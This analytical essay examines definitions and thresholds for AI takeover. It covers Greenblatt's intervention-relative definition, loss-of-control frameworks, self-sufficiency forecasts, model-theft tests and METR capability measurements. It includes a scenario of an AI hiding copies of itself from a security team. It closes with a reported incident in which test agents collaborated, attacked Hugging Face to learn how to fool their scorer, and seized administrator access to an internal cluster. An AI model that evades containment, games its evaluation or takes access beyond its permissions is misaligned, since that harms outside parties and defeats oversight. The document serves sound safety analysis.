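Greenblatt said an AI could meet the definition in two ways. It could be capable of taking over by itself, in a way that nobody could prevent by acting on human institutions. Or a group of people could take over almost immediately with its help, and then be strong enough to resist any intervention.

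The human route covers the case that the commenter's repair to the 25% definition left out, in which a small group uses an AI that it can switch off at any time. Speed is essential because a coup that takes two years gives courts, armies and other countries time to respond. Forethought thinks a very small group, or even one person, could stage an AI-enabled coup in an established democracy. The fewer people who need to know about a plot, the less warning everyone else is likely to get. If the plotter is the head of government, one of the institutions that would normally respond to a coup is already supporting it.

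### The hidden copies again

Greenblatt discussed a case almost identical to the opening one. He said that a rogue deployment inside OpenAI wouldn't by itself make an AI takeover-capable if outsiders could defeat the attempt by imposing substantial security improvements on OpenAI. By that standard, the AI in the data centre case isn't takeover-capable for most of the invented calendar, because the security team could still wipe the copies.

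The copies reach hardware in several countries in August, and the team needs three weeks to find and wipe them all, so the last useful day to call the team is 10 July. From 11 July the AI is takeover-capable under this definition, although every copy is still in the same data centre and the AI is no cleverer than it was in January.

The label therefore describes a model's situation as much as the model itself. If a second company installed the same model on 11 July and the model started hiding copies there that day, it would be takeover-capable at one company and not at the other. An evaluator who wants to judge the model alone could assume that the attempt begins today with the model's ordinary access, but would also have to assume when people find out. If the attempt starts on 1 April, people have about fourteen weeks to notice it and call the team. The same model could meet the threshold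 at a company that checks its logs twice a year but not at one with good monitoring.

### Whether delay counts as prevention

The commenter who had criticised the 25% definition raised a new objection to this one. They asked what plausible intervention would stop China from having a better than 25% chance of taking over if, as in the older definition, no other country could build powerful AI. China could develop its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground. Stopping it permanently seemed extremely hard to the commenter, who thought Greenblatt must either count delay as prevention or count very drastic actions as "plausible".

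Greenblatt answered that he was trying to account for delay. He wanted to identify the stage at which "aggressive intervention by a bunch of parties is potentially still too late".

A blockade that sets a project back by a week shouldn't count as preventing it. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, for instance by cutting its networks or power, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If people relax containment before they have neutralised the AI, they are back where they began, and a hostile system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices in the meantime.

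It would be sensible to count a delay as prevention if people are at least as able to stop the takeover at the end of the delay as they were at the start. A one-year blockade would count if the blockading countries can repeat it, or if they spend the year building defences. If it works only once and they build no defences, it only postpones the takeover from 2031 to 2032.

Greenblatt's answer is also ambiguous because a response that is "potentially still too late" might well succeed, whereas one that "no longer suffices" has failed. If the best response would leave a 10% chance of takeover, many people would call it sufficient even though it could come too late. A government would be wise to worry about the earlier stage, when the best response might fail, but the wording of the definition better fits the later stage, when it would no longer suffice.

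### Three related thresholds

Other researchers have defined similar thresholds without using the term "takeover-capable". Their definitions differ on whose efforts count and what those efforts have to achieve.

In a set of forecasts for 2026, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance of "unrecoverable loss of control" by the end of the year. She defines this as a population of AI systems running outside the control of any person or organisation, and robust enough to survive a well-coordinated attempt by the US military to destroy or subdue it. She gave near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance, and most of her 0.5% came from the possibility that such automation would arrive mid-year and very quickly lead to AI far beyond human ability.

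Her threshold is much easier to apply than Greenblatt's because it names the US military. That also makes it harder to meet, since hidden copies that could survive a police raid wouldn't necessarily survive an army. In other respects her threshold is lower, because the AIs only have to survive outside human control. A population that did so on well-defended hardware would qualify even if humans still ran nearly everything. Her definition also requires something to have happened, while Greenblatt's requires an AI to be able to bring something about. A coup in which the AIs obey a chief executive throughout would never meet her definition, but it could meet Greenblatt's.

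The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the usual definition of loss of control, in which there is "no clear path to regaining control". Gruetzemacher quotes a different test from the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), under which control is lost if regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The change settles the data centre case, which the older wording left open. Three weeks of work by one team isn't extremely costly, so under the newer wording the company hasn't lost control in this sense, even while it doesn't know that the copies exist. However, if people could certainly stop an AI by shutting down every large data centre on Earth, the path would be clear but extremely costly, which would count as loss of control in the 2026 edition but arguably not in the 2025 one.

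Greenblatt's test is closer to "impossible" than to "extremely costly", because a very expensive intervention can still be plausible. Gruetzemacher uses the boundary between the two to decide how to prepare. People need response plans if regaining control would be extremely costly. Those plans are useless if it would be impossible, so people need to change the world beforehand to make the scenario merely costly. One of his examples is keeping humans in physical control of the rapid shutdown of energy infrastructure.

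Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a common definition of loss of control and found none. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They say that under this wording, loss of control has arguably already happened, for example when a coding AI wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. That incident wouldn't count under the 2025 report's wording, because regaining control was simple.

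They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions from governance documents. Twelve of these were concrete enough for a rough estimate of economic damage. The group then proposed three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. It stays below about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from an American assessment of national risks.
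- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, though containment is possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as with human extinction.

The line between bounded and strict is close to an intervention test because it depends on whether people can still stop the harm, but the data can't show where that line falls. The group meant to plot severity (how many people suffer and how badly) against persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). It used the same damage estimate for both, so the chart couldn't show a scenario as both devastating and easy to interrupt. The group also left out human disempowerment because the outcome is so uncertain. The chart would therefore omit a takeover in which everyone lived comfortably but had no say, which is among the cases a definition of takeover most needs to handle.

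Stix and colleagues also propose a "state of vulnerability", a threshold that comes before loss of control. Society reaches it when an AI has, or could get for itself, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something triggered it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, such as when older GPT models were asked about one rare string of characters and explained the word "distribute" instead.

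This is closer to a capability-only definition than to Greenblatt's, because society can be in a state of vulnerability while its safeguards are holding. The paper calls loss of control "suspended" in that case. The data centre company is arguably in this state from January, when it finishes training the model and gives it access to the code that runs the machines. Greenblatt's threshold comes in July. The January date is useful for knowing when safety starts to depend on the safeguards, and the July date for knowing when the safeguards can no longer be rescued.

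Apollo's researchers think a state of vulnerability will very probably lead to loss of control eventually, because each deployment adds another chance of it. If every deployment carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred deployments would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if safeguards improved so that each deployment was half as risky as the one before, starting from 1%, the total risk would stay below 2% however many there were. The researchers are right that nobody can show in advance that the risk is zero, but their conclusion also requires that the risk per deployment fall too slowly to keep the total low, and they give no numbers for that.

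### Could prevent and would prevent

Suppose an AI would have a 40% chance of taking over if it tried and nobody responded, but the best plausible response would cut that to 5%. If the threshold is a 25% chance of takeover, the AI is takeover-capable under a capability-only definition but not under an intervention-relative one.

Now suppose there is only a 30% chance that anybody makes the response. The overall risk is

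0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40% = 29.5%

which is above the bar again. People could prevent the takeover, but they probably wouldn't. The chance of a response would have to rise to about 43% to bring the overall risk down to 25%.

There are good reasons to expect institutions to do less than they could. Someone has to decide that the situation is serious enough to act, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that industry safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. People may also not want to act. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying customers because many people liked it. That was a commercial decision about a harmless product, but the same reluctance would be much more serious if people depended on a dangerous system for work, defence or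 companionship.

Some writers distinguish a hard point of no return, when AI can stop people from turning it off, from a soft one, when people no longer want to turn it off. A sceptic asked why the soft one would be irreversible, since political will comes and goes. The person who proposed the soft point replied that AI interests might capture institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern was left. Until that happens, the sceptic is right, and a soft point of no return means only that the chance of a response is low, though it could rise again.

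An AI that chose when to act would widen the gap. Suppose ordinary months and months when a war or an election distracts institutions are equally common, and the 30% is an average of 50% in the ordinary months and 10% in the distracting ones. An AI that waited for one of the distracting months would have a chance of success of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%. If the AI is good enough at telling when institutions would respond worst, its chance of success depends on how they would respond then, rather than on average.

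A forecaster should use a "would" definition, since 29.5% is the better forecast. A government deciding whether to respond should instead compare 40%, the figure without a response, with 5%, the figure with one. Basing its decision on the 29.5% figure would be circular, because that figure already includes a guess about what the government will decide. If the response also depends on an ally or an AI company, the government has to predict what they would do. Each decision-maker should therefore treat its own actions as things it could do and everyone else's as things they would or wouldn't do, which means that two governments can correctly give different answers about the same AI.

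Greenblatt's "plausible" is closer to "could" than to "would". This suits his purpose, which is to identify when alerting the world stops being worthwhile. In the example, a campaign that made the response certain would reduce the risk by 24.5 percentage points, but under a definition based on "would", the campaigners might have concluded that they had already passed the threshold.

Under either reading, an AI can become takeover-capable without changing at all if institutions weaken. If the chance of a response falls from 50% to 30%, the overall risk rises from 22.5% to 29.5%, which is above the 25% threshold. If the government closes its only team able to carry out the best response, and the next-best one leaves a 28% risk, the AI becomes takeover-capable even assuming people do everything they can. Institutions can also lose skills without anyone deciding to cut them. The *International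 AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. That is a modest decline in one medical skill and only weak evidence about security teams, but a team that let AI do its searching might not discover how much skill it had lost until it could no longer trust the AI.

Institutions can also raise the threshold. Gruetzemacher argues that better defences would make recovery possible in more cases and would deter an AI considering an attempt, because it would be less sure of winning. Under an intervention-relative definition, evaluators would therefore need to test the people who are supposed to stop the AI, as well as the model itself, to decide whether it is takeover-capable. For example, a security team that says it needs three weeks to intervene should have to show in a drill that it can do so in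 that time.

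## Substitutes: self-sufficiency and the harm from one theft or one release

Some researchers have tried to replace "could this AI take over?" with a question that is easier to answer. Cotra would ask whether AI systems could survive without people. The commenter who criticised Greenblatt's 25% definition would ask how much more likely a takeover becomes if someone steals a particular model or its developer misjudges when to release it.

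### AI that could outlive humanity

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they rely on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra, who works at METR, proposed this milestone as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence" after the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 basically qualified as that. She disagreed, partly because the model couldn't yet run a vending machine profitably, and she also thought the term was too easy to water down.

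To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply, their chips and the buildings around them, probably with swarms of robots. They would also have to multiply. At first they could make their code more efficient to fit more copies on the same hardware, but those gains would run out. They would then need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would run short of some materials, heat or pollute their surroundings, and face dangers such as geomagnetic storms, so they would also need to discover new science. Cotra says AI systems clearly can't do all this today.

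A model could have every necessary skill and still not be self-sufficient. Suppose two countries run the same model. In one, it operates the robots that build and maintain the power stations, while in the other, human crews do that work. If everyone died, the AIs in the country with the robots would keep the electricity on, but those in the other might lose power before they could build the robots they needed.

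Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a longer delay will forecast a later date, and the difference will reflect a real disagreement about the future.

She also considered forecasting when AI systems "could take over the world if they were working together", but found this "much more confusing", partly because it is unclear what counts as takeover. Two forecasters who expected the same events would still give different dates if they disagreed about whether Greenblatt's AI cartel had taken over. They would agree much more easily on whether a power station could run without its human staff.

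Self-sufficiency is still closely connected to the worst kind of takeover, in which an AI kills everyone. An AI that did this before it could maintain its own power supply would soon stop running, so to survive, it would have to become self-sufficient first.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she gave it a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026. That was five times the chance she gave to unrecoverable loss of control, in which AIs would also have to withstand the US military. In the main route she saw to self-sufficiency, AI would quickly come to outperform the leading human expert in every field. It would then work out how to run all the physical processes it needed with the 10,000 or so humanoid robots that companies currently produce,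 or with other existing machines.

Those figures are now old. In *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), Cotra checked her predictions about easier tasks, such as playing video games and solving olympiad mathematics problems. AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She didn't think this should automatically raise her figures for extreme outcomes, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

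METR then reported in November that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, mostly because AI helped with the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years and wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her forecasts for self-sufficiency would probably be higher now than in January. Outsiders can't check much of the basis for such a change, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative.

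In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee give forecasts for self-sufficient AI that are decades apart. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years.

Lee's view comes largely from watching robots that already worked spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote then that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

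Humanoid robots have harder problems. Lee thinks that their hands still fall well short of human hands, which can pick up something fragile without crushing it. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Cotra thinks that the robots' limited intelligence holds them back more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

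The AIs would still need a lot of robots. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots. If companies make 10,000 this year and double production every year, the total will pass 100 million in the fourteenth year, even if no robot ever breaks. If they triple production every year, the total will almost reach 100 million in nine years. So if self-sufficiency takes 100 million robots, production would have to grow much faster than doubling every year to meet Cotra's ten-year median.

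But she thinks there are other routes besides robots. Superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee agrees that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. They disagree about how quickly AI far smarter than people could invent radically new technology, and this explains much of the gap between their forecasts.

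Lee also questions whether the AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that AIs may become good at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Her point about profit is persuasive for chip factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the factories can make, but less so for small jobs elsewhere in the economy that few companies would gain much by automating.

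Those small jobs are the best reason to expect self-sufficiency to come late. Lee thinks companies will use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot that can't walk. As long as the person is cheaper than a humanoid robot, the company has no reason to automate the remaining work. But self-sufficiency requires AI to do the whole job, so it could arrive decades after AI runs nearly everything else.

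### Taking over before the robots are ready

Suppose that in 2032 an AI gains control of the armies, police and communications of every major country. It still needs 20 million people to mine ore, repair power lines and service chip factories. It pays the people who work, cuts off food to those who refuse, and reads every message so that nobody can organise against it. In 2047 robots replace the last of these workers, and the AI becomes self-sufficient. Humanity lost control in 2032, so a government that waited for self-sufficient AI as its warning would be fifteen years late.

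The workers would have some leverage over the AI, because it couldn't run for long without them. To use it, they would have to stop work together and survive the blackout that followed, since the power lines that supply the AI also supply their homes and hospitals. If they could do that, the takeover wouldn't yet be irreversible, but otherwise the AI's dependence on them wouldn't help them much.

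Cotra accepts that AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. She says developers certainly shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. Lee thinks an AI could theoretically run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do. He hopes people wouldn't tolerate it.

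In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and could succeed. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself on this subject. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people who worry about such risks still think they are more likely a few years away than a few months. Overthrowing one government also isn't the same as taking over the world. But even if Christiano's date is a few years too early, human crews would probably still be running the power stations when the attempt came.

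AI could also become self-sufficient without being able to take over. Cotra defines self-sufficiency for a world where all humans have died, so nobody is fighting back. A fully automated industrial complex in a desert might keep itself running for centuries in such a world, even if an air force could destroy it within hours today.

In the debate with Lee, Cotra calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy. She would like to track how many humans the AI population still needs, which she guesses is in the tens of millions today. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group of people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site to do whatever the robots can't. Even if he is right, a fall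 from 30 million to 3 million would be a useful warning long before the number reached zero. Tracking the number would first require working out which jobs in AI production still need people, and Cotra says she is craving a detailed map of them.

Even full self-sufficiency might arrive unnoticed. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can make at least some progress in a field with no human help. Farming hasn't reached adequacy despite its machinery, because the combine harvesters would stand still if nobody could work on farms. A self-sufficient AI population would need at least adequacy in the production of AI, including chips, factories and power plants. But people are unlikely to hand an industry over to machines as soon as the machines can barely run it, so they might not discover that it had reached adequacy until much later.

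### What one theft would add

The commenter objected that the 25% definition counts power from an assumed monopoly as the model's own. The commenter's own tests are meant to isolate what the current models contribute by comparing two futures that are as similar as possible except for one mistake.

In the theft test, the mistake is letting someone steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power could use to run the model. In one future, AI developers immediately get security good enough to protect all their later models. In the other, a thief takes the current weights first, and the developers then get equally good security. Theft is catastrophic if it makes an AI-assisted takeover significantly more likely, for example at least twice as likely:

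P(takeover | theft now, later models secure) ≥ 2 × P(takeover | no theft now, later models secure)

Suppose the risk of takeover is 10% without a theft. If stealing a company's newest model would raise the risk to 22%, the model passes the test, meaning that its theft would be catastrophic. Last year's model fails the test if stealing it would raise the risk only to 11%.

The two futures must have equally good security later on, because otherwise the difference between them would come more from later models than from the stolen one. The table also includes invented figures for a world in which later models are easy to steal.

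| Risk of takeover | No theft now | Theft of last year's model | Theft of the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later models are secure | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| Later models are easy to steal | 25% | 25% | 28% |

If later models are easy to steal, the theft of the newest model raises the risk only from 25% to 28%, because the thief could soon steal a better one. An evaluator who used these figures would conclude that the newest model hardly needs protection, just because the company is bad at protecting its models.

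The opposite mistake is to compare a future with no thefts, at 10%, with one in which a thief takes last year's model and later models are also easy to steal, at 25%. Last year's model would then seem to pass easily, although its theft adds at most one percentage point and later models account for the rest.

Much of the work that would prevent a theft this month would also help prevent one next year, so a company deciding how much to spend on it should count both benefits. The theft test estimates only how much of the danger comes from the company's current model.

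### Six months of bad judgement

The release test concerns the danger of a developer mistakenly deploying a power-seeking AI that nobody controls. It compares a future in which developers immediately become good at judging this risk, and from then on never deploy a model when doing so would cause more harm than good, with one in which they become equally good at it six months later. If the delay at least doubles the risk of takeover, say from 10% to 22%, bad judgement about power-seeking AI is already catastrophic. If the delay raises the risk only to 11%, current models are probably too weak for a bad decision to matter much.

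Both futures have to include good judgement afterwards, for the same reason that the theft test has to include good security afterwards. If developers were going to make reckless decisions for another ten years, six more months of them would hardly change the total.

The commenter deliberately assumed that developers would become good at deciding when to deploy a model, rather than good at aligning or controlling it. Suppose a company has only a misaligned model, and its rivals are about to deploy misaligned models too. The risk of takeover is 30% if the company holds back, because its rivals' models would face no competition, and 25% if it deploys the model under close supervision. A company with perfect judgement would deploy the model and still face a 25% risk. The commenter considers this dilemma a big part of the threat, and it would disappear if the test assumed that companies could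 align their models.

The six-month comparison isn't well suited to judging a single release. A company might release four models in that time, including a much stronger one in the fifth month, and the test would combine their effects. The result also depends on how careful developers already are. If they weren't going to deploy anything dangerous, the two futures would be almost the same, no matter how dangerous the models in their data centres were. To judge one model, an evaluator could compare releasing a power-seeking version of it with holding it back, assuming in both cases that every later model is handled with good judgement.

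### Doubling is a poor bar

A model passes the theft test if its theft would raise the risk of takeover from 1% to 2%, but fails if the theft would raise the risk from 40% to 60%, because 60 is only one and a half times 40. Yet the theft adds 20 percentage points to the risk in the second case and only one in the first.

The test is also harder to pass when the risk of takeover is already high. Christiano puts that risk at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If the risk without a theft were 50%, a theft could double it only by making takeover certain, and if it were above 50%, no theft could double it. Assuming good security later might lower the starting risk, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

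Suppose a security upgrade would cut the chance of a theft from 30% to 10%. If a theft would raise the risk of takeover from 1% to 2%, the upgrade lowers the overall risk by 0.2 percentage points. If a theft would raise it from 40% to 60%, the upgrade lowers it by 4 points. Protecting the model that fails the test would therefore bring the company twenty times the benefit. A bar of, say, five percentage points would avoid this problem. The thefts that raise the risk from 10% to 22% and from 40% to 60% would count as catastrophic, and the other two wouldn't.

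Greenblatt said he had rejected notions like these in favour of his 25% definition because they "seemed even worse to think about", and didn't explain why. They do require imagining developers who suddenly acquire excellent security or judgement, which is a strange scenario to assign probabilities to. But some errors cancel out in a ratio. Someone who underestimates every risk by half will put the risks at 5% and 11% when the true figures are 10% and 22%, and will still find that the theft more than doubles the risk. With a fixed 25% threshold, the same person could put a true risk of 30% at 15% and wrongly conclude that the model was below it.

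### Which decisions they can inform

Self-sufficiency is most useful for forecasting. Cotra notes that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast, so forecasters need a target everyone understands the same way. Self-sufficiency is much less useful to a company deciding what to do with its newest model, because a thief could do a lot of damage with a current model even though none is part of a self-sufficient population.

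The theft test is better suited to decisions about securing model weights. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal by the time AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. That speedup is a reasonable sign that security matters more, since a thief might use the stolen model to speed up research too. But the danger also depends on what else the thief could do with the model and how good the thief's own AI already is, and the theft test accounts for both.

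The single-model version of the release test can help a developer decide whether to approve a release, but a model that is held back can still be stolen. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's worry that if companies built very powerful AI and delayed deploying it for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of the systems leaking or being stolen. A developer that considers a model too dangerous to release should therefore also estimate the harm from its theft, ideally before training begins, because a thief could take the weights as soon as they exist.

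## How close the AI systems of 2026 come

Nobody has tested whether a current AI could take over, so the evidence from 2026 is indirect. METR has measured the difficulty of the tasks AI can finish and how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In July, several hundred AI agents attacked an outside company without being told to, which gave researchers a rare chance to see what such systems do when containment fails.

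### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then sets AI agents the same tasks. For each AI it fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k determines how quickly the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon.

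The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI that completes a two-hour task usually does so several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

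Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as about 4 hours (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates are closer to four months. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year.

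METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite contains too few tasks hard enough for the newest models. If a model passes nearly every task, the suite cannot establish the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time. Changing the tasks also changes the estimates for models well within the suite's range. When METR enlarged the suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

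The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. If those times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any milestone by about five months. That hardly matters for forecasts over decades, but it is longer than the few months that Greenblatt's definition gives institutions to respond.

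A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking people 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

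These figures are mainly relevant to capability-only definitions, and they cover only some of the skills a takeover would need. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check. They don't require the AI to persuade a general to help it or to keep a plan working while a security team tries to stop it. A long time horizon should raise an estimate of P(takeover succeeds | the AI attempts it, W), but nobody knows how to convert a horizon in hours into that probability.

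In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

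The weakness in judgement is some reason to doubt that current models could plan a takeover, since nobody can mark takeover plans automatically, so an AI can't practise making them until it succeeds. This weakness is less reassuring about the parts of a takeover that resemble METR's older tasks, such as breaking into computers.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Greenblatt's original definition counted takeovers in which an AI first builds a more powerful AI. How close today's models come to that kind of takeover depends largely on how much they contribute to AI research.

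After an 11-week investigation, METR found in November that AI had roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, and was confident that the company hadn't achieved it by scaling up training compute faster. Human researchers still run the process, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

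In an informal poll, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is much more than 1.9, and the self-reports may be too high, but both figures could be right. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.85 times faster. The overall speedup could then rise quickly if AI learned to do the other half. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

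The estimate surprised some well-informed people. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little or no human help. thezvi also points out that the acceleration is clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models included. From the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

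There are other explanations for the faster progress. Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the progress. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out spending as an explanation, because money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments. Even the people who saw the redacted material found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

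Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Greenblatt had given a similar assessment in August, when he told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that AI could already match people who are mediocre at machine learning research, but that mediocre research isn't very useful.

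Naam presents the strongest evidence that current AI is less capable than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at real work inside the companies. He calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks would predict the same success rate on tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows the code might finish the same task up to ten times faster.

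A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If success at real work also doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months, so the gap alone would delay a forecast by less than two years. But Naam argues that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October. If he is right, the delay could be far longer. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, though, and OpenAI changed its method between its two publications.

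### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed. According to Greenblatt's summary, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

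Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that the agents rarely gave up. On 8 July an agent working on one of the unsolved tasks left a request for help where other agents could find it. Others replied, and the exchange grew into a message board.

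Wijk and Cotra, both of METR, and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were trying to pass their test. They had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to check their method. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

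The attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed its own part in it. Agents then turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the agents to the attack and began containing them. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, before the pauses in training.

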